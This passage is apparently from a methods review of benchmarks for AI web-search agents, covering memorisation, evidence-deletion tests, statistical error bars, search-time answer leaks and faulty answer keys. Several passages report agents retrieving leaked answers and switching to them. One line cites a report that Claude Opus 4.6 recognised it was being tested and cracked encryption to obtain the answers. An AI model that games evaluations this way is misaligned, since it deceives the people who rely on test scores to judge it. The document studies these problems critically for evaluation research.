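| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. The team concludes that agents mostly guess an answer from memory and use search to confirm it, a pattern they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence". In their view, a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turned up nothing useful.

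In the BrowseComp-Plus runs examined in the same study, more than half of every model's queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in the search results. This share grew as the search went on. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Misleading documents could also explain the fall to 6.2%. Many of the remaining documents look relevant but lead to wrong answers, so an agent that trusted them would do badly. Testing with only irrelevant documents would show how much of the fall the misleading ones cause.

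The instructions also differed. Closed-book models had to commit to their best guess, while models given the usual search prompt had to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. An agent that found no support and said so would score zero, although many users would prefer that to an unsupported guess. To separate these effects, the team could have instructed both groups to guess and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

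Guessing first can also be a sensible way to search. BrowseComp uses questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, so a person who thought they recognized the university in a question would look it up first. An agent also doesn't need every supporting document it retrieves, since each question has about six. The experiment shows that agents often fail to give answers they could have recalled, but it is weaker evidence that they can't follow a lead they didn't already suspect.

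### Questions too recent to remember

The paper LiveBrowseComp introduces a benchmark of the same name to test agents on facts they couldn't have memorized. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, with widely reported events filtered out.

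One example asks for the title of an art film with a single director and lead actor. The clues include a production company named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three people tried each LiveBrowseComp question, and the team dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Other reviewers checked that the answer was unique and that no older page could replace the recent evidence. A separate group, who spent at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the questions they tried from BrowseComp and 31% from LiveBrowseComp, so LiveBrowseComp seems about as hard for people as BrowseComp.

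Without tools, every model scored below 2%, so the filters worked. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, these results cover nine models, which had scored between 11% and 44.5% on BrowseComp's questions. The next table gives the average accuracy over four runs with search tools.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
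| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

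The drop was 25 to 40 points according to the paper's abstract, but the two DeepSeek models lost less than that. The agents also solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, as we would expect if they were checking answers they already suspected. That cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

The team attributes the drop to the loss of remembered answers. That probably explains a large part of it, but the models' closed-book scores don't predict their drops very well. MiniMax had by far the highest closed-book score of the six models in the previous table, yet its drop was only about two points larger than those of Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.0. GLM 5.1 had a larger drop than MiniMax, with a closed-book score about half as high.

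Some of the BrowseComp scores may also come from a different set-up. The team says it ran every model in the same scaffold and without context management (summarizing or trimming earlier steps so that an agent can search for longer). But its BrowseComp scores for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 are identical to those that Chu and colleagues published three months earlier. So is DeepSeek v3.2's score of 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, which the earlier table marks as using context management. If the team copied these scores, the results being compared differ in scaffold as well as in questions.

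This matters most for the claim that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. The paper reports that BrowseComp's rank correlation is 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp and 0.87 with BrowseComp-ZH. But most of the disagreement with LiveBrowseComp comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.92. DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score also depends heavily on context management, since Chu and colleagues list it at 51.4% without and 67.6% with. The same three models lead both lists, and overall the rankings changed much less than the scores did.

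The agents also relied on one search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly. The questions prevent models from answering from memory only temporarily, because a model trained on data from after early 2026 could have learned these facts. The team has kept copies of the benchmark so that others can repeat the test, but the benchmark will need new questions to keep testing search on facts that models don't know.

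### Bamboogle one step at a time

Closed-book tests can also show whether a model fails a multi-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts or because it can't combine them. Alazraki and colleagues found little or no compositionality gap on Bamboogle. They had experts split each question into its two steps. For a question about which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus, the steps would be "What was the first spacecraft to approach Uranus?" and "Which rocket launched Voyager 2?" The second question contains the answer to the first, so a model can answer the second without solving the first.

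Sixteen open models with 3 billion to 141 billion parameters answered both the steps and the whole questions. On average, the models got each step right 69% of the time, both steps right for 53% of the questions, and the whole question right for 52%. The one-point gap between the last two figures means that, on average, the models lost almost no accuracy when combining the facts. If getting one step right had no bearing on getting the other right, the models would have got both right only about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). They did slightly better, presumably because a model that gets one fact about a subject right is more likely to get another right.

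The average hides some cases where models failed to combine steps they could answer. In a little under a fifth of the cases where a model got the whole question wrong, it had answered both steps correctly. These cases made up to 9% of all questions. In about as many cases, a model answered the whole question correctly but missed a step when asked it separately. For individual models, the gap ranged from 6.4 points (eight questions) in the expected direction to 4 points (five questions) in the opposite one.

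The prompt probably helped narrow the gap, since it included two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Models that had to answer immediately might still have trouble combining facts. But search agents normally reason in steps, so the gap is probably small for them too.

### Whether correct answers depend on every fact

A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show that the model used the whole chain of facts. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by supplying the relevant passages and then deleting the evidence for one step at a time. In the perfume question, the test might delete the passage that names Britney Spears as the singer behind Curious. A model that still answers McComb, Mississippi either remembered the missing fact or reached the answer without it.

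Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), uses only questions that the model answers correctly with all the passages:

BNR = the average, over those questions, of (deletions that make the answer wrong / deletions tested)

A two-hop question scores 1 if deleting either of its two passages on its own makes the answer wrong, and 0.5 if only one of the deletions does. The researchers also deleted similar amounts of background text to check that the missing evidence caused the errors. The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

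| Dataset | Correct with all passages | Correct with one step's evidence deleted | Correct with background deleted | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |

MuSiQue does best, as we would hope from a dataset designed to block shortcuts, but answers still stayed correct after nearly three quarters of the deletions. On 81 questions from FRAMES, the BNR was only 6.6% to 8.1%. That figure may be less typical, because the researchers selected the questions and had a model work out the chain of facts. They also gave the models long passages from the Wikipedia articles that FRAMES links to, and these can repeat a deleted fact in other words.

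To find out why so many answers survive, Tao and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue questions. They replaced the people and things in each question and its evidence with invented ones, and split some facts into two statements that the model has to combine. They also added false trails that lead to other answers. In the perfume question, a false trail might describe another singer who only advertised the perfume, and give her birthplace.

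In a test on 73 questions, the invented names and rewritten evidence raised the BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the false trails raised it to 91.3%. Before the false trails were added, the model still reached the answer after 42% of deletions. Memory can't explain this, because no model can remember the birthplace of an invented singer. The model probably used clues in the remaining text, such as the only birthplace mentioned. Both memory and such shortcuts therefore seem to help models answer without the deleted evidence.

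A low BNR doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence it was given. A person who already knows where Britney Spears was born might still rely on a passage that says so. The experiment also leaves out searching, which is much of what a search agent does. But it does weaken the common inference that a model with a high score on three-hop questions can reason through three facts, since the model may have needed only one or two of them.

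### Screening out remembered answers

Developers have a practical reason to remove training questions that a model can answer from memory. If the model answers a question correctly on every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward, so under GRPO every attempt's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If it remembers the answer only some of the time, training can reward attempts in which the searches were useless. Chu and colleagues remove questions that are too easy or too hard because a model learns little from them.

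DeepResearcher's developers screened for memory directly, by dropping any question that the untrained model answered in at least one of ten closed-book attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of dropping the question is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 40% when *p* is 5%, 65% when *p* is 10%, and 97% when *p* is 30%. The screen therefore removes many questions whose answers the model recalls only occasionally. It also removes questions that are easy to guess, since ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question would all be wrong only about once in a thousand times.

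Screening a test set this way is harder to justify, because different models can answer different questions without searching. If researchers removed only the questions that one model could answer, that model would start with a closed-book score near zero, while other models could still answer some of the remaining questions without searching. Removing every question that any model could answer would be fairer, but the set would shrink with each new model and earlier scores would no longer be comparable. Screening against just one 7B model would remove 27 of Bamboogle's 125 questions.

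LiveBrowseComp selects facts by date to avoid favouring one model, but this requires new questions every few months. For an existing benchmark, it is simpler to keep all the questions and publish a closed-book score beside the main one, as FRAMES did. Publishing the closed-book result for each question would also let readers calculate how often an agent succeeds on the questions it couldn't answer from memory.

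## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a score

A benchmark score has random error from two sources, the choice of questions and the agent's variation from run to run. In four complete runs on GAIA's 53 Level 1 questions, the business agent Leni's total varied by only one correct answer. Because all four runs used the same questions, they show only the run-to-run variation. On 53 other questions of the same kind, Leni's score could plausibly have been 10 points higher or lower.

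### More questions or more runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar ones. The aim is to estimate the agent's average score over that whole supply. If an agent answers n questions T times each, the variance of its average score is

variance = between-question variance / n + within-question variance / (n × T)

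The between-question variance is how much the agent's chance of success differs from one question to another. The within-question variance is how much its results differ when it repeats the same question. Adding questions reduces how much both contribute to the score's uncertainty, but adding runs per question reduces only the contribution from within-question variance.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a budget of 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within a question. The standard error of the mean score is 68% lower with 100 questions run four times each than with 10 questions run 40 times each. Extra runs per question make sense once an evaluator has used every question, which happens quickly on small sets like GAIA and Bamboogle.

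The correct way to estimate a score's uncertainty from repeated runs is to average the runs for each question and then measure the spread of those averages. A common mistake is to treat every run as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 on each of GAIA's 26 Level 3 validation questions 64 times, and it got 44.2% right. The correct method gives a 95% interval of 16 points either way, while treating the runs as 1,664 separate questions gives about 2 points. The paper's general advice includes the faulty formula, but its reported results use the correct method.

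Questions that come in groups cause the same problem. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, wrongly applies that figure to repeated runs. MuSiQue may have a milder version of the problem because it builds its questions from a shared stock of one-fact questions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct values about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

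### Intervals for single scores

Most papers on search agents report one run. For answers marked right or wrong, the approximate 95% interval is then

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

This includes both kinds of error, because a single run on a sample of questions is subject to both.

| Test | Questions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 73% | 65% to 81% |
| GAIA, text-only validation questions | 103 | 75% | 67% to 83% |
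| Random sample from a large Wikipedia set | 512 | 62% | 58% to 66% |

The margins are about 8, 8 and 4 points either way. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula works badly for small sets and extreme scores. If an agent got all 26 Level 3 questions right, the interval would have zero width, as if another 26 questions were certain to go the same way. The interval also covers only random error, so a lenient judge can raise a score by several points without making the interval wider.

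### Comparing two agents on the same questions

DeepResearcher's largest lead over its best trained rival was 7.2 points on Bamboogle, where it got 91 questions right and R1-Searcher got 82. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.728 × 0.272 / 125 + 0.656 × 0.344 / 125) ≈ 0.058

The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from about −4 to +19 points, so on this evidence alone, R1-Searcher could be the better agent on questions like these.

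But both agents answered the same questions, and a paired test can use that. Some questions are hard for every agent, and Miller points out that looking at the difference on each question removes much of this shared variation. For right-or-wrong answers, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which the agents got the same result. If *b* is the number of questions only DeepResearcher got right, and *c* the number only R1-Searcher got right, the test calculates

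(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the agents were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. Here *b* − *c* is 9, but the result also depends on how often the agents disagreed. If DeepResearcher alone answered 12 questions correctly and R1-Searcher alone answered 3, the result is 4.3, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. If those counts were 20 and 11, the result is 2.1, and chance remains a reasonable explanation.

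A paired test compares two agents question by question, so the totals in a comparison table aren't enough to run one. Researchers have to publish each agent's mark on every question, or the answers behind those marks. They also have to test both agents on the same questions, which isn't guaranteed when two groups each draw their own sample of 512 from a larger set.

DeepResearcher leads R1-Searcher by 9.6 points on 512 Natural Questions items, as scored by the judge, so the overall comparison between the two agents doesn't depend on Bamboogle. Even without pairing, the interval for that lead is about 4 to 16 points. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for DeepResearcher's overall advantage, which leaves differences in training data and tools.

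### Sixty-four runs per question

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com published a study in which they ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions. They also ran eight set-ups 64 times on each of 50 random FRAMES questions. A language model judged the answers, and runs that failed or took more than two minutes counted as wrong.

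Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = between-question variance / (between-question variance + within-question variance)

An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on a given question, so all the variation comes from some questions being harder than others. An ICC of 0 means its chance of success is the same on every question, and all the variation is between runs.

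The table gives the GAIA results. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures but not reported there, is the chance that two runs on the same question would get different marks. That chance is twice the within-question variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
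| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

The last column shows that GPT-5's results at Level 3 changed from run to run about twice as often as GPT-4o's, which suggests that GPT-5 was less consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it was both more accurate and more consistent, because its ICC is twice as high. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it failed nearly every question nearly every time, which is consistent behaviour but leaves little difference between questions. A higher ICC can therefore mean that an agent's results vary less between runs, or just that the questions separate more clearly into ones it can and can't do. The two models' ICCs would be easier to compare if their accuracies were similar.

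The ICC is more useful for deciding how many runs to do, because it is the share of a single run's variance that would remain no matter how many times the agent repeated the test. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only about 13% with an ICC of 0.75, and by about 45% with GPT-4o's ICC of 0.304 at Level 3.

Estimates of the intraclass correlation from a few runs tend to be too high. GPT-4o's Level 3 estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. The paper attributes the drop to early overestimates of how much the questions differ, and recommends 8 to 16 runs for Levels 1 and 2 and at least 32 for Level 3. Much of the overestimate probably comes from the paper's formula, which uses the spread of the question averages without subtracting the run-to-run noise they still contain. Subtracting that noise should give a decent estimate from fewer runs.

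On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.735. Two runs of GPT-5 would disagree about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was less consistent on both measures. The other six set-ups had ICCs between 0.617 and 0.713.

These results also show that 64 runs do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small set of questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 68.4% on FRAMES and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 66.4%, each with a margin of about 11 points either way. Those scores come from 50 questions, 6% of FRAMES, and GAIA has 26 validation questions at Level 3. The paper's margin of 9 points for GPT-5 on GAIA Level 1 also looks too narrow, because the reported variance implies about 12.

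The two-minute limit may have added to the differences between runs, because an agent that usually needs about two minutes would sometimes run slightly over and fail. The researchers didn't check how consistent the judge was either. Their employer has an interest in how people evaluate search agents, but none of the agents they tested was its own.

### Reliability on GAIA

Users may care as much about whether an agent can repeat a success as about its average score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions, using the same scaffold. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever possible, but the results still varied. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes how the model behaves and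 can increase the error from the choice of questions.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as

consistency = average over questions of (2 × share of runs correct − 1)²

A question scores 1 if all five runs get the same mark, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if two do. The agents on Princeton's results page, *Benchmark*, range from 0.58 to 0.84. Converted to the measure in the last column above, this means two runs on the same question disagree about 26% of the time at 0.58 and 10% of the time at 0.84. An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so its figures are unreliable.

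Like the ICC, this measure should be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the page got 12.9% of questions right but ties for the highest consistency, because failing a question every time counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is also why some models became more consistent as the questions got harder.

After each question, the agent reported its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.97, so the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 62 points for the worst agent and 3 for the best. Recent models were better calibrated.

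An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. To measure how well it does so, Rabanser and colleagues calculated how often an agent was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the agents scored between 0.57 and 0.80. The most accurate agent, which got 79.2% of questions right, had the lowest score, so its stated confidence would give users almost no help in finding its wrong answers.

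A test of robustness to rewording used GPT-4o to rewrite each question five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score is accuracy on the new versions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy.

The wording may not account for all of that loss. GAIA questions often depend on exact details, and a careless rewrite can drop one or give away part of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and one of the rewrites asks for the population of Paris. A person would need to check the rewrites before we could treat the whole change in accuracy as a weakness of the agent.

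The agents seemed to cope much better with faulty tools, but the test was probably too easy to show much. Most agents lost almost no accuracy when a program interfered with a fifth of their calls. According to the published pseudocode, however, the program retries a failed call up to three times, with rising odds of success, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent has to deal with.

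### Estimating each question's pass rate

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate the agent's chance of success on each question separately. They start with a range of possible pass rates and update it after every run. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first and the agent passes 8 of 10 runs, the updated estimate has a mean of 0.75, with about a 9% chance that the true rate is above 0.9. Adding up these chances across all questions gives an estimate of how many the agent gets right more than 90% of the time.

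GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was tested with web search on 27 GAIA questions. It passed 17 of them (63%) in a single run, but averaged about 54% over repeated runs. Probably only six questions had a pass rate above 90%. For someone who needs a dependable agent, that count is more relevant than either score.

Kher and colleagues write that a single run overstates reliability, which is true if a reader assumes the agent can be trusted with all 17 questions it passed. The gap between 63% and 54% is weaker evidence, because it amounts to between two and three questions and could be due to chance. The repeated runs may also have scored lower because they chose words more randomly, while the single run always used the model's most likely next word.

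The method can also reduce the number of runs needed by next running the question where another run should help most in determining whether the pass rate is above 0.9. A question the agent has passed five times out of ten needs few further runs, because its pass rate is almost certainly below 0.9. One it has passed ten times out of ten may need more, since there is still about a 31% chance that its rate is below 0.9. On GAIA and another agent benchmark, choosing questions this way took about 43% fewer runs than going through them in order. But the method treats the 27 questions as fixed, so its estimates don't include the error from having only 27 of them.

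### What a three-point gain would need

Many method papers claim gains of around three points. Miller gives a formula for how many questions it takes to detect a gap of a given size in a paired comparison:

n = 7.85 × (D + W₁ / T + W₂ / T) / gap²

W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' within-question variances, and T is the number of runs per question. D is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the agents' chances of success, which is small when the same questions are hard for both. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none.

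Miller's example assumes no variation between runs and sets D at 1/9. Detecting a gap of 0.03 then requires 969 questions. But search agents' scores vary between runs, so the next table uses figures close to GPT-5's on GAIA Level 2, with a between-question variance of 0.19 and a within-question variance of 0.06 for both agents. The correlation measures how similar the difficulty of each question is for the two agents. It might be near 0.8 for two versions of the same model, though that is an assumption.

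| Runs per question | Questions needed, correlation 0.5 | Questions needed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 1,710 |
| 4 | 1,920 | 920 |
| 10 | 1,760 | 770 |

Bamboogle and GAIA are too small to detect a three-point gain, since even with unlimited runs an evaluator would need about 660 questions in the most favourable column. With GAIA's 165 validation questions and a correlation of 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 10 points with one run per question and 6 with ten. The 824 questions in FRAMES would be enough to detect a three-point gain between two similar agents if each ran ten times, and the 2,417 in MuSiQue's development set would be enough with one run each.

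Averaging over several datasets also reduces the uncertainty of a score. Zheng and colleagues' average over seven sets is about as precise as a single test of 2,500 questions, even though Bamboogle's 125 questions get the same weight as the 512 from each of the other sets. This precision is enough to detect a three-point gain between similar agents, but not quite enough if the agents find different questions hard.

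These numbers apply to two finished agents. To show that a training method adds three points, researchers also need to train the model more than once with each method, because a second training run on the same data can produce a better or worse agent.

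## Leaked answers and faulty answer keys

More questions and more runs reduce random error, but they can't correct faults in the test. If an agent finds the test's leaked answers online, its score will be too high. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly will lose points.

### How answers leak during a test

In 2024, a developer working with GAIA's public validation questions noticed that Bing had indexed the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. A search for the title of a paper mentioned in one question returned a snippet with the question and its answer, so an agent could have copied the answer without opening a page. GAIA's maintainers then restricted the page to people who log in and accept its terms. The leak didn't affect the test questions, whose answers are private.

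Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds a test question and its answer on the web during the test. It can happen even when the questions are newer than the model, unlike remembering an answer from training.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happened to three Perplexity search agents. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address that contained the benchmark's name. They flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one HLE run, the agent compared its answer with the leaked one and switched to the leaked one.

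Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Rerunning the same questions gives better evidence than comparing flagged questions with unflagged ones, which may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, for example, the agents did no better on flagged questions than on the rest, but blocking the site still lowered one agent's accuracy on the flagged questions.

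The 3% figure is a rough estimate of how common leaks are. The program looked only for Hugging Face addresses containing "hle", a string that also appears in words like "athlete", so it could count unrelated pages and miss leaks on other websites. The result also depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### Leaks in medical question sets

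Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also checked what the retrieved pages contained. In a study from June 2026, they ran an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical sets and looked for three kinds of leak:

- **Metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests a copy of the benchmark or a site with exam questions.
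- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves both the question and its correct answer.

A program checked each page's address and measured how much of the question's text appeared on the page. A language model then judged whether the page gave the answer. In a hand-checked sample from one dataset, this method found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms, though the sample contained at most a dozen leaks.

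The table shows how often the agent found an explicit answer. The last two columns give the accuracy of its tentative answers when it found the leak and one turn later.

| Question set | Questions | Questions with a leaked answer | Correct at the leak | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
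| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The agent clearly used the leaked answers, but they helped less than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues counted a turn with no tentative answer as wrong, so some of the low figures come from runs in which the agent hadn't yet given one.

They report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). Leaked answers can't explain all of this difference, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The 77 questions may have been harder.

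MedMCQA gives a better idea of what widespread leaks can do. The agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right, and about 85% of the others. If both groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points:

0.243 × (94.9 − 84.7) ≈ 2.5

Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research answered 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks probably added very little.

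### Anthropic's corrections to BrowseComp scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp score. An improved detection program flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still got 8 of them right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also reran 11 flagged problems, but only 5 remained correct. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

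Anthropic used a stricter method for its single-agent scores, marking the newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning the problems. This method would have lowered Opus's multi-agent score to 85.94%. Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of what an agent can do without leaked answers, since an agent that found one might have solved the problem anyway.

The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred it was taking a test and obtained the answers.

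### How much leaks matter

The effect of leaks on a score is

rise in score = share of questions with leaks × gain in accuracy on those questions

Opus's flagged problems made up 0.9% of BrowseComp, and its accuracy on them fell by 27 points once the leaks were removed, so the effect on its overall score was about 0.24 points. If Han and colleagues' 15% means percentage points, the effect on HLE was about 0.5 points. Both effects are small compared with that of a new search engine or scaffold, which can change scores by 10 points or more.

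Only ten questions separate the top nine entries on GAIA's official leaderboard, so a few leaked answers could move a system several places. Leaks also help most on questions the agent couldn't otherwise answer, and those difficult questions are often the ones that separate strong agents.

Leaks may not help every agent equally. In the 100-question MedQA test, the share of questions with leaked answers was 60% for the agent Gemini Deep Research, 9% for Step and 0% for Valyu. Valyu searches selected professional sources, which probably protected it on MedQA. But when Wang and colleagues tested it on questions written from articles in PubMed, a medical database it can search, they found leaks for most of the questions, reporting the rate as 78% in one part of their paper and 65% in another.

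What counts as a leak depends on what the test measures. In a test of medical reasoning, the article behind a question may give away too much. In Bamboogle or FRAMES, the agent is supposed to find the Wikipedia articles behind the question, so it gets an unfair advantage only if it finds a page that gives away the answer to the test question itself. The leak rates for medical questions therefore don't apply to these benchmarks.

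### Wrong and outdated answer keys

GAIA's users have started at least five discussions about validation answers they believe are wrong. In July 2026, a Hugging Face user called anivenu audited all 165 public questions and judged 27 (16.4%) defective. Anivenu's corrected version, *GAIA-Verified*, changes the answers to nine of those 27 questions and leaves out the other 18.

Most of the defects involved sources that had changed or questions whose literal wording led to a different answer from the annotator's. For example, a database might have recalculated its figures since 2023, or a website might have deleted a page. Plain mistakes by the annotators were less common. Two answers required an article such as "the", so an agent that followed GAIA's instruction to leave out articles would fail both questions.

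The 16.4% comes from one audit, and people can disagree about whether a question is too ambiguous to keep. But anivenu published the evidence for each verdict, so others can check the verdicts.

FRAMES answers can also go out of date, and 5.5% of them did before its release. Its makers added dates to some questions, which should slow this down but probably won't stop it, since editors can still correct or remove facts in Wikipedia articles.

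MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA record the chain of facts behind each answer, but the supplied documents don't always support every link. Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026) reported in *CONRAG* that at least one link was unsupported in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15.1%) and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultihopQA questions (1.4%).

These figures don't mean that 15% of MuSiQue's answers are wrong, because the researchers counted a link as supported only if every word in the relevant names appeared in the right documents. If the chain includes "Catholic Church" and the document only describes someone as a Catholic bishop, the link fails. A language model also identified the starting point of some chains, and it was right in 92 of the 100 cases checked. The final answer was missing from the documents for only six of the 2,066 MuSiQue questions, which suggests that completely unsupported answers are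 rare.

Unsupported links matter more when researchers score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. When Bänziger and colleagues excluded the affected MuSiQue questions, the share of links their system recovered rose from 28.4% to 32.4%. Some of the system's apparent failures may therefore have come from faults in the reference chains.

### Why key errors limit the top score

If an agent answers every sound question correctly but never matches a faulty key, its highest possible score is

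1 − share of questions with faulty keys

GAIA's validation set has 27 defective questions out of 165, which limits scores to 138/165, or 83.6%. An agent that scores 80% could be answering nearly all of the sound questions correctly.

An agent can score above this limit by matching faulty keys. It might interpret an ambiguous question as the annotator did, find an old copy of a page that has since changed, or find the leaked answer. A validation score well above 83.6% is therefore a reason to check the agent's answers to the defective questions.

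The hidden questions may have fewer faults. If 16.4% of them were defective too, about 49 of the 301 would have faults, but CustomGPT.ai's leading entry got only 20 wrong. Either the hidden answer key is better or the system matched many faulty answers. Nobody outside the GAIA team can check this directly, because the answers are private.

Correcting a key can also raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that matches the original keys on 124 of the 165 validation questions scores 75.2%. If it matched none of the 27 faulty keys but had the right answer to all nine that anivenu corrected, it would score 133/147, or 90.5%, on *GAIA-Verified*. If it matched all 27 faulty keys, it would score 97/147, or 66.0%. Researchers who kept an agent's answers can rescore them without rerunning the agent.

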